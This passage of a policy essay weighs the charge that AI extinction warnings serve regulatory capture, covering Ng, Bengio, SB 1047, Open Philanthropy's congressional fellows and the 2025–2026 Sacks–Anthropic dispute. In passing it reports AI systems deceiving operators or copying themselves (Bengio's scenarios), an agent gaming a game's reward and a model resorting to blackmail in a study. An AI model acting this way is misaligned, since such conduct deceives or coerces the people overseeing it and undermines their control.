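Citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he also argued that other people's estimates were higher because people overestimate the likelihood of disasters they can picture. Someone asked about a catastrophe with a 0.0001% chance, he said, will probably give a larger number. This argument assumes, but doesn't show, that the true chance is tiny, which Bengio disputed. Bengio admitted that nobody could be very confident about dangers that researchers hadn't reproduced in a laboratory, but said all the academic work he knew of pointed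 to catastrophe as "a distinct possibility, not a remote one".

Ng did ask Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy and other agencies to develop risk scenarios, including catastrophic ones, and estimate how likely each was. Many risk advocates would have welcomed this research.

#### Who gains, in two versions

In his October letter, Ng listed individuals, non-profits and legislators as having a financial incentive to spread fear, and mentioned corporate lobbyists in the next paragraph. Legislators, he wrote, could boost their campaign contributions by acting tough on technology companies. In his written statement for the Senate, he put large companies first and left legislators out. He may have wanted to be polite to the senators. Still, the change is a small example of how an audience affects what a speaker says about motives, even when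 the speaker has no obvious reason to protect that audience.

Ng described what companies would gain from licences and reporting requirements and left the senators to infer that some were seeking them for that reason. His statement contains no evidence that any particular company had acted on this incentive.

#### Motors and blenders

Ng mainly recommended regulating the uses of AI rather than the underlying models. He compared a model to an electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can power a dangerous medical device or machinery in a bioweapons laboratory, so governments regulate medical devices and weapons rather than motors. He likewise objected to Biden's executive order measuring a model's risk by the amount of computation used to train it, because a small model can also give bad medical advice or write disinformation.

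He preferred to measure risk by what an application does and how many people it reaches. A chatbot with 100 million users would have to be more transparent than a research project with 100. That would protect start-ups, and it suits harms that grow with the audience, such as disinformation. But in the scenarios that worry Bengio, a system might deceive its operators or copy itself before it is released. It would have no public users then, so a rule based on reach would treat it as harmless.

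Bengio accepted computation as an imperfect proxy because the most capable systems of the time needed extensive training and regulators often can't know what a system can do before someone builds it. The comparison with motors is weakest here, because developers could not predict what a larger model would do the way an engineer can predict what a larger motor will do. Ng is right that a threshold based on computation does nothing about the misuse of small models, but a government could have both kinds of rule.

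#### What Bengio and Bourgon asked for

Bengio wanted developers to bear the burden of proof, as drug companies do. Anyone planning to build a potentially catastrophic system would have to show that it was safe before fully training it. The government would be able to stop development, and a regulator would hold an off-switch. He also proposed government-funded, non-profit labs in several democracies, partly because he shared LeCun's fear that a few organisations might end up controlling AI.

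Malo Bourgon, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was more pessimistic. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he says that the systems of 2023 posed no existential threat, but that extinction was the most likely result if developers built smarter-than-human AI before learning how to align it. He wanted a government office with the power to license frontier development, a registry of advanced chips, and work towards an alliance that would confine the most powerful hardware to a limited number of monitored clusters. Governments and militaries would not be exempt. Countries in a wider coalition would commit not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

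Bourgon also used Ng's argument about money against him. He wrote that the soaring valuations of AI companies gave them an almost insurmountable incentive to keep building more capable models, even if those models were dangerous. Both men could be right, because a company may want to keep building and also want the law to stop others from doing so.

### Baptists and bootleggers

LeCun replied to Hinton's point about resigning that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. On this view, Hinton could be completely honest and still do harm. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, called the belief in existential risk a quasi-religious ideology and said that Big Tech was using it to promote products and strengthen its position.

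The investor Marc Andreessen had given the best-known version of this argument in June 2023, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He took it from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that regulation often has two kinds of supporters. During Prohibition in the United States, Baptists made the moral case for banning alcohol, which they believed ruined lives. Bootleggers profited from the ban because it removed their legal competitors. The two groups didn't need to conspire or even like each other.

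In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI might destroy humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from competition by start-ups and open-source software. He added that some apparent Baptists are paid to be alarmed, and that bootleggers tend to get what they want. His own firm invested in start-ups that such a cartel would shut out.

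The theory explains how sincere warnings could serve someone else's interests, which accusations of lying and conspiracy don't explain. Like other arguments about motive, it can't show whether the Baptists are right.

The bootleggers-and-Baptists argument also works only if both groups want the same rule, and in late 2023 they largely did not. Bourgon wanted to stop the labs from building what they had set out to build. In October, Bengio and Hinton had joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. A lab hoping to limit competition would have disliked both ideas. The danger for the Baptists is that lawmakers might compromise by requiring a licence but giving regulators no power to refuse one, which would give the bootleggers what they wanted.

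### How rules could shut out competitors

Regulation can favour large firms because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Reading the law, testing the model, writing the reports and dealing with the regulator take about as much work for a company with a hundred customers as for one with a million.

Suppose a licence costs $2 million a year. A company with revenue of $1 billion would spend 0.2% of it on the licence. A company expecting revenue of $4 million would spend half, and would probably never start. The large company would come out ahead if competition from such firms would have reduced its profit by more than $2 million a year. A duty to spend a third of the research budget on safety would not have this effect, since a small firm would spend less in proportion to its budget. Lawmakers can also exempt small firms from fixed duties. Ng himself cited American workplace-safety rules,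 which are stricter for large employers.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may also earn nothing from each user, and they can't perform duties that assume they still control the model. They can't switch off a model that is already on thousands of other people's computers. A law that required Bengio's off-switch would effectively ban open-weight release of the models it covered, even for rich developers. LeCun's fear that open-source AI might be "regulated out of existence" was reasonable on this point.

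Bengio, however, was prepared to accept that result for the most capable models. He noted that people had removed Llama 2's safety protections for a few hundred dollars, and he wanted a regulator, rather than the head of a company, to decide whether a powerful model could be open. A lobbyist protecting his market and a scientist worried about misuse could propose the same restriction, so the harm a rule would do to open-source developers doesn't show which of them was behind it.

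Large companies did have a motive. In a leaked memo from earlier in 2023, someone at Google conceded that open-source developers were doing things with $100 that Google struggled to do with $10 million. The memo shows that someone at Google was worried about competition, but it doesn't show that Google responded by frightening legislators.

### Testing the charge against the rules of 2023

If the labs had captured American policy by October 2023, Biden's executive order should show it. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and to share the results of safety tests, but it did not require a licence. Bengio called it an important first step but noted that it imposed no controls.

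A rough calculation indicates which companies the reporting requirement affected. If one chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the threshold would take nearly 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A company that can spend that much on one training run can afford to report it, and a small start-up would not have to report at all. The order was therefore a poor way to protect the leading labs from new competitors, because those labs would be the first to cross the threshold.

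The rule could still become more burdensome. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would cover smaller companies unless the government raised it. Once officials have a list of companies that must report, they can also add stricter requirements later. Both possibilities are reasons to watch how the rule develops, but neither is evidence that the labs designed it to exclude anyone.

The EU's AI Act was a better example for Ng's argument. In a later letter, *Keep Open Source Free*, he praised the act for assessing the risks of particular applications, such as software that sorts job applicants. But he objected that it also placed onerous reporting duties on anyone developing a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build products), including organisations that planned to release open-source code. Such duties could produce the fixed costs he was worried about. The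 claim that large companies had asked for them in order to burden smaller ones is separate.

Smaller companies were also trying to influence the law. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, Marcus describes how Cedric O joined the quarrel on X in late November, on LeCun's side. O, a former French minister, now worked for the French AI start-up Mistral, and Marcus thought he had arguably reversed his position on regulation. Marcus wanted strict European rules on generative AI so that big technology companies would not "run the world", and LeCun gave nearly the same reason for opposing strict rules.

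The strongest evidence for Ng's charge is Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023. He said the government should consider licensing the most capable AI models, which is the policy Ng attacked. He also said he didn't want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. AI as Normal Technology's *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* objects that the industry leaders who signed that month's extinction statement had proposed rules that "would further cement their power".

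A licence for only the most capable models would have applied first to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and next to companies trying to catch up with them, including Meta, which was giving its models away. Ng's suspicion is therefore more plausible if the aim was to exclude a very large company with an open-weight model than if it was to exclude the small entrants he usually mentioned. Even then, Altman could have made his proposal because he feared such models or because he feared competition.

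LeCun accused the labs of lobbying on a massive scale, but the posts journalists quoted don't name a bill or clause that any of the three men had asked for. Internal documents might show what the labs intended. Without them, a clearer test would be the companies' public positions on a specific bill that said who had to comply. California's legislature received such a bill in February 2024.

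## 2024: The fight over California's SB 1047 and the interests on each side

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024, five months after publishing an outline for comment. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. The California Senate passed an early version in May by 32 votes to 1. Start-up investors then campaigned hard against it. By July Wiener was comparing the fight to that between the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*, according to Fortune (2024).

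### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million.

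The first drafts counted only operations, and Wiener added the $100 million condition to keep start-ups out. At the prices assumed earlier for Biden's executive order, 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $140 million, so the condition made little difference at first. But if the price of computing later halved, a model at the threshold would cost $70 million and fall outside the bill.

The bill defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from an AI system that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition did not mention extinction. It included other harms of similar gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

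Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan explaining how it would test for dangers. The developer did not need a licence, but it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 it would need an outside audit every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and it could not punish employees who reported dangers. Fines could reach 10% of the computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

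Lawmakers weakened the bill in August, and Anthropic had asked for the most important change. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that the earlier version let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before they did any harm. The amended version let him sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had happened. The final text clearly sets this condition for fines, but it lists court orders separately without it, so a judge might still have been able to step in earlier.

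The lawmakers also dropped a planned Frontier Model Division, whose five-person board Andrew Ng had called a great target for lobbying and regulatory capture. They replaced it with a nine-member board that included a seat for the open-source community. Members could not hold a financial interest in any company the board regulated, although one had to come from the AI industry.

### Supporters, opponents and the capture theory

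The Center for AI Safety had published the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023, and its lobbying arm helped draft SB 1047 and co-sponsored it. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supported the bill in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), calling it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Bengio told TIME that he doubted companies would deal with the risks on their own while racing for market share and profit.

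Some support came from people with other concerns. The Hollywood union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill, apparently because its members feared that AI would copy their voices and take their jobs, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. At least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI also signed a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom about the bill, according to the encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told critics that the slowdown they feared would not happen (The Nation, 2024).

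Ng, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, opposed the bill. So did OpenAI, Meta, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter in The Batch in June, Ng extended his comparison between AI models and electric motors. He wrote that if the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use of a motor, they would close down or make only tiny motors. That might mean fewer guided bombs, but it would also mean no blenders or dialysis machines. The comparison fits a law that punishes developers for any harm their models do, but it fits the final bill less well, because a developer who had taken reasonable care would not have broken it.

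Most large AI companies did not welcome SB 1047, which is evidence against the claim that they promote fear of extinction to get rules that shut out competitors. Groups representing the largest technology companies had opposed the bill since February, months before the start-ups became vocal, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

| Who | Likely effect of the bill on them | Position |
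|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety duties for its next large models | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Safety duties for its next large models | Asked for weaker enforcement, then neither supported nor opposed the result outright |
| Meta | The same duties, which are harder to meet for open-weight models | Opposed |
| xAI | Safety duties once its models were large enough | Elon Musk, its owner, supported the bill |
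| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | No direct duties for most of their start-ups, but possibly fewer open models to build on | Opposed |

The positions of OpenAI and Anthropic are good evidence against the simplest form of the capture theory. Anthropic leaned towards the amended bill, but Fortune (2024) reports that it had been heavily involved in keeping the bill from burdening developers too much. A company trying to exclude its competitors would have had no reason to make the rules easier on everyone.

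Sam Altman had suggested in 2023 that Congress consider licensing the most capable models. It is still possible, on a narrower theory, that OpenAI wanted licensing because it can keep competitors out of the market, but not SB 1047, which mostly created duties for companies already in it. OpenAI might also simply have preferred one federal law to a different law in each state. Its opposition to a milder measure than the one Altman had raised makes him look less serious about regulation than his testimony suggested, but that is a different fault from using fear to get a law passed.

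Musk called his endorsement a "tough call". The bill would have imposed costs on his own lab, which makes his support more credible, though he was also trying to catch up with OpenAI and might have welcomed anything that slowed it down. The employees' letter is harder to explain by self-interest, because many signatories probably owned shares in companies the bill would have regulated.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

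In July the bill's supporters were also accused of having a financial interest in it. Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that had launched publicly that week. Its products seemed able to supply the kind of data that the bill's audits would require. If so, Hendrycks's organisation was helping to write a law that would bring customers to his company. Pirate Wires also reported that the center had received about $10 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

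Gray Swan (2024) answered six days later. The company said that it took no position on the bill, that it was not an auditing company and did not intend to become one, and that its business did not depend on the bill. Hendrycks would nonetheless give up his entire stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict", and would stay on as an unpaid adviser.

Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest while he held shares in Gray Swan. Even if the company never audited anyone, a law that made AI companies prove they had been careful would probably have increased demand for its security tools. He should have seen this before a journalist did. But he kept supporting the bill after he could no longer profit from it through Gray Swan, so the shares are unlikely to have been his main reason. He had already taken a similar precaution at xAI, which he advised for $1 a year and no equity, according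 to TIME. His career was harder to give up. He led an organisation whose purpose was to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe, and its donors would hardly have expected him to conclude that the risk was negligible.

### The fellows in Congress

Critics had also accused Open Philanthropy of buying influence in Washington. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's summary of the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), the three senators who worked most closely with Chuck Schumer on AI each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

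A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such placements. Most of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find posts lasting a year or two. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes Open Philanthropy as Horizon's initial funder and reports that most fellows specialised in AI or biotechnology. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the AI industry was placing its own people in Congress, where they might write the rules for AI.

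Horizon replied that it did not exist to pursue particular policies and did not screen applicants for their views, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that the two organisations were separate and denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. The New American also quotes him as saying that Horizon's founders started the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy, an arrangement that lasted until Horizon could pay the fellows itself.

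These replies answer the charge that Open Philanthropy gave the fellows orders, but a funder can have influence without giving any. By paying for experts in AI and biotechnology, it made sure that offices heard more about the subjects that worried it. Stretton's description of the fellows as the industry's staff is too simple, because a foundation, not an AI company, paid for them. Still, the foundation had close ties to the industry, since it had funded OpenAI and its main donor had invested in Anthropic.

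Blumenthal's office is the most suspicious case, because Ng thought licensing would protect large companies. Lazzaro does not say that the fellow wrote the licensing proposal, and Congress had not passed it when California took up SB 1047. The fellows worked in federal offices, so they had no official role in the California bill.

Lazzaro also reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. If each of 15 fellows cost $200,000 a year, the programme would cost $3 million, less than a twentieth as much. Spending is an imperfect measure of influence, because fellows already work in the offices where lobbyists have to ask for meetings. Still, the fellows were competing with a much larger lobbying effort, most of which had nothing to do with extinction.

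### What the opponents stood to lose

Andreessen Horowitz had a large financial stake in the bill. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, the firm wrote that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers, and offered this as a reason to trust its knowledge of the field (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). It does know the field well, but it would also have lost money if the bill had made those companies less valuable. The firm denied that it was fear-mongering and said its concerns about start-ups were substantive. It argued that large software companies have "armies of lawyers", while a start-up would have to hire expensive outside lawyers.

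In 2023, Marc Andreessen warned about "bootleggers" who profit from regulation that other people sincerely support. The same reasoning applies to people who profit from the absence of regulation. His firm opposed SB 1047, as did academics who worried about open research, and the firm could benefit from their good reputation even if they were honest and didn't know they were helping it.

LeCun worked for Meta, which gave its models away. Training its Llama 3.1 405B had already taken more than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a later model might well have crossed the bill's main threshold. LeCun had said in 2023 that the real catastrophe would be control of AI by a few companies, and Meta's strategy fit that view. But he was already sceptical of the extinction warnings by 2015, long before Llama existed, so the bill can't have caused his scepticism. It is less clear whether he would have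 campaigned as hard if he had worked elsewhere.

Ng had also dismissed the danger for years before anyone proposed such a law. But by 2024 his interests included Coursera's online courses and a fund that invested in start-ups. Both would probably do better if developers could use cheap open models without worrying about the law. Ng presented his opposition as a defence of open-source contributors who couldn't afford lobbyists, auditors and lawyers, and he did not mention his own investments in any of his three letters about the bill.

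Asking the investors to do what Hendrycks did would be unfair, because their business is owning shares in companies. Disclosure is a more reasonable standard, and Andreessen Horowitz met it in its letter to Wiener.

### Jail for developers

Readers can check both sides' claims about the bill against its public text, whatever the motives behind them. Y Combinator organised a letter from start-up founders which claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim had some basis, because in June and July the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but it was otherwise wrong. Perjury in California requires deliberately stating something as true while knowing it is false, so a developer who tried to predict how people would misuse a model and got it wrong would not have committed it.

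Wiener (2024) called the claim a "scare tactic" in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, so people who thought the extinction warnings were fear-mongering now faced the same accusation.

Ng's version was more careful but still misleading. He correctly wrote in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that perjury could lead to "fines and even jail time". He then asked how a team could swear to an analysis of the harms its model might cause when even leading researchers weren't sure. The team could have honestly said that it wasn't sure. He had a stronger point when he worried that a jury might decide years later that a developer's precautions had not been reasonable. That risk would have remained in the final bill, but the developer would have faced civil liability rather than prison.

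Andreessen Horowitz's better objection was that officers would protect themselves by listing every risk their lawyers could think of, which would make the statements less useful to the state. The firm cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once companies disclosed more than a certain amount. This problem is plausible even if no officer goes to jail.

In August, lawmakers replaced the perjury clause with ordinary civil liability for lying to the government in official documents. Brookings thought this might make little practical difference, because prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury.

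### Start-ups and open models

Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The July text had no dollar figure for fine-tuning, but it covered only fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would have cost about $42 million at the prices assumed above. Few small start-ups could have reached that threshold by accident. Lawmakers later added the $10 million minimum, which mattered mainly for the future, when computing would be cheaper.

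The firm then said that at least three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold. They did, but their developers had trained them from scratch, and this lower threshold applied only to someone who fine-tuned a covered model. Wiener pointed out that no public model had yet used 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The firm also thought that anyone who modified a covered model would have to obey the law. Brookings considers this a misreading of "developer", which the final text defines as a person who initially trains a covered model or spends enough on fine-tuning to pass both thresholds.

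Li argued that the bill would end open models because developers can't shut down copies that others have downloaded. Lawmakers had tried to fix this on 20 June, but the wording was still ambiguous when Li objected. One part limited the shutdown duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", a category that included unmodified copies, while another applied the duty to "a covered model" with no such limit. The August version added the limit there too, so developers would not have had to be able to shut down copies outside their control.

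The duty to take reasonable care still applied to open models. Brookings notes that people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and Ng agreed that nobody knew how to prevent this. A developer who released a model's parameters would therefore have to assume that some people would use it without safeguards. Releasing the model would be acceptable unless it could help someone cause mass casualties, in which case it would probably be negligent. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* predicted that the bill would freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level, but that would happen only if the next generation of models were that dangerous, or if fear of lawsuits kept developers from finding out whether they were.

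This is awkward for sceptics. If they are right that the danger is science fiction, careful testing should have found no unreasonable risk, and open-source developers would have faced only some paperwork and legal fees. The bill would have blocked releases mainly if the danger its supporters feared was real. The sceptics' best reply is that courts make mistakes and volunteers can't afford lawyers. This is a serious point, though volunteers would be unlikely to spend $100 million on a training run.

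Wiener also described the bill inaccurately, making it sound milder than it was while accusing his opponents of exaggerating its harshness. In his July letter he wrote that only "large labs, not startups" would have duties under the bill, but Andreessen Horowitz could point to start-ups that had raised well over $100 million to train models. He also claimed that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe followed. According to Brookings, the bill had no such limit until Anthropic's amendment in August.

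### The veto and "We won!"

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had come out against it, and OpenAI then sent a letter opposing it. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely criticises the letter for making few arguments of its own and relying on the opposition of Pelosi and other members of Congress.

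Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could make the public feel safer than it was, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, without considering whether the use was risky, for example because it involved critical decisions or sensitive data. He wrote that any rules should be based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

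The complaint about risky uses is close to Ng's view that governments should regulate applications. Addressing the complaint about small models, however, would require a law that covered more developers. Newsom also wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with anyone who said there was "no problem here to solve". He opened by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, so the state also had an economic interest in the outcome.

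Ng's next letter in The Batch, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, appeared on 2 October and began "We won!" He quoted Newsom's demand for evidence but left out his passage on the need to act before a catastrophe. Readers might have concluded that Newsom shared Ng's view of the danger, but Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state had to prevent a catastrophe and disagreed with him only about how.

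Ng thanked LeCun, Li and several people from the open-source community, as well as the investors Martin Casado, Garry Tan, Marc Andreessen and Roelof Botha. Later in the letter he warned that some people still had "incentives" to pass such laws and to use science-fiction stories about superintelligence to advance their agendas. He did not mention the incentives of the investors he had thanked. His warning may have been correct, but his readers needed to know about both sets of incentives.

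Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of massive corporations in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Parts of his bill returned in California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, and in New York's RAISE Act. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

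## 2025 to June 2026: The charge from the White House, industry and Ng

About two weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a White House official directed at Anthropic the accusation that Ng had made against unnamed companies in 2023. The quarrel began with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), a speech that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave at a conference in Berkeley and published on 13 October 2025.

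Clark compared humanity to a child frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but people who turn on the light today, he said, find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He expected AI to go further than almost anyone thought, and was "deeply afraid".

Clark gave two reasons for his view. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, had described an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game for points. Instead of finishing the race, it circled in one place where it could keep hitting the same target, repeatedly catching fire. Clark thought language models had the same problem, because developers reward them for something that only roughly matches what people want. He also noted that AI tools were already writing parts of the software that labs would use to build the next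 models.

In a preface, Clark said it made no difference to his argument whether AI systems were truly self-aware. But in the speech he said he was sure that the pile of clothes was "coming to life". Dafoe and Russell had tried in 2016 to explain that the danger does not require a conscious machine, and Clark's imagery made that point harder to convey.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). He also said it was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Sacks could accuse Anthropic of this and still believe the danger was real. *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, a hostile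 review of the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, credits the podcast with repeatedly agreeing that existential risk from AI is real.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei (2025) listed those areas in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. They included a $200 million defence agreement and support for Trump's plans to expand the energy supply. The statement does not mention extinction. This is evidence against the charge that Anthropic's strategy was to frighten the government, though Amodei may have thought that this audience would respond better to talk of beating China.

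The White House had other reasons to dislike Anthropic. Amodei had supported Kamala Harris for president, and Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* cites a report that his company had refused to let federal law enforcement use its AI for domestic surveillance. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) described possible hypocrisy on both sides. Sacks came from the same wealthy technology circles that he accused Anthropic of serving, and Anthropic said it feared AI while spending billions to advance it.

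### The laws Anthropic backed, and the money on each side

Anthropic had taken public positions on specific laws, so Sacks's accusation is easier to check than most claims about motive.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures. According to Amodei, it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so the law it supported covered Anthropic but not start-ups. He also said that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers.

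It is still reasonable to suspect, more narrowly, that the law favored Anthropic, which already published a safety policy and so had less to do to comply than a rival without one. But writing and publishing such a document costs little for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue, and OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it".

Sacks had a better argument about the failed moratorium on state AI laws. The White House had backed a ten-year ban because it thought 50 sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation. Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt", and Amodei objected that it offered no federal standard in place of the state laws. Without it, states could pass laws far clumsier than SB 53, with no exemption for small companies, and Anthropic had helped to leave them free to do so. However, the Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, which suggests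 that senators had many reasons of their own and that Anthropic was not "principally responsible" for what the states did next.

Anthropic's interests are easier to see in its position on exports. Amodei wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He pointed out that Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing to sell its services to companies under Chinese control. But he argued for the export limits on national security grounds, so they are a poor example of a company using fear of extinction to get the rules it wants.

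Both sides also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) aligned with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, opposed strict regulation of AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum essay by a technology founder, puts the group's funds at $125 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action to help counter Leading the Future. Google and Meta started a separate committee in California with $10 million, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*.

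Anthropic was paying for political influence, as Sacks's theory would predict, but the other side had more than six times as much money. The spending also shows that the labs no longer shared a single interest. In 2023 Yann LeCun had accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for the same thing, but by 2026 OpenAI's allies and Anthropic were funding opposing campaigns.

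### Whether fear sells

Sacks left his White House post in March 2026, when his 130 days as a temporary government employee ran out, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. On his podcast in April, he made a different charge, that Anthropic used fear to market its products.

Anthropic had just announced that it was holding back its newest model, Mythos, which had found thousands of security flaws in widely used software without human guidance, some of them decades old. Anthropic was working with about 40 companies to fix such flaws before a wider release. Sacks saw a pattern of alarming findings accompanying new products, and cited GPT-2 and a study in which an AI model resorted to blackmail. GPT-2 was OpenAI's model, although Amodei and Clark worked there at the time. Sacks conceded that the worry about Mythos was more legitimate than the earlier ones.

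The timing proves little, because labs test a model shortly before they release it and publish the results with it. Clark's example of a model that seemed aware of being a tool came from the safety report on a model that Anthropic had launched a month earlier. Alarming results would therefore cluster around launches even if marketing played no part. Stronger evidence of a marketing motive would be that Anthropic had delayed publishing a finding until a launch, or had suppressed a reassuring result. In the case of Mythos, the people who maintain the software could also check whether the flaws were real, which nobody can do with a forecast of extinction.

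Jensen Huang of Nvidia had made a related complaint in January on the podcast No Priors. He admitted it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely, but said well-respected people had "done a lot of damage" with stories about the end of the world, according to TechSpot. He thought no company should ask governments for more regulation, and called the intentions of those who did "deeply conflicted", according to Slashdot. He also argued that gloomy stories discourage people from investing in the work that would make AI safer, according to Çelebi (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams "doomsday" AI narratives*.

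Huang's last point conflicts with the theory that labs profit from spreading fear, because a lab would damage its own business if frightening stories scared investors away. Perhaps such stories attract venture capitalists and put off everyone else, but neither Huang nor Sacks offered any measurements. Amodei reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. Years of warnings had therefore not driven customers away, but the growth doesn't show that the warnings attracted them, since many were buying a tool that was good at writing software.

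Anthropic probably did benefit in two other ways. Axios thought the company's campaign for regulation might help it recruit scarce researchers who care about safety. Anthropic could also present itself as the careful company in a dangerous industry, which may appeal to banks or hospitals choosing a supplier.

Huang had his own stake in the dispute. China had reportedly approved purchases of more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips by the end of January, and Amodei was campaigning to prevent such sales.

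Clark had said in his speech that he spoke publicly about the danger because decisions about AI were passing from a small elite to the public, who had a right to know what people inside the labs believed. He urged listeners to force companies, including his own, to publish data on employment, mental health and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Sceptics might cite his remark that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" as evidence of fear-mongering. But he also told his colleagues to spend less time persuading people that AI might go wrong in particular ways and more time listening to unions, social groups and religious leaders, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy of frightening people.

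### Whether Anthropic acts as if it believes the warnings

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but a revised policy, in force from 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

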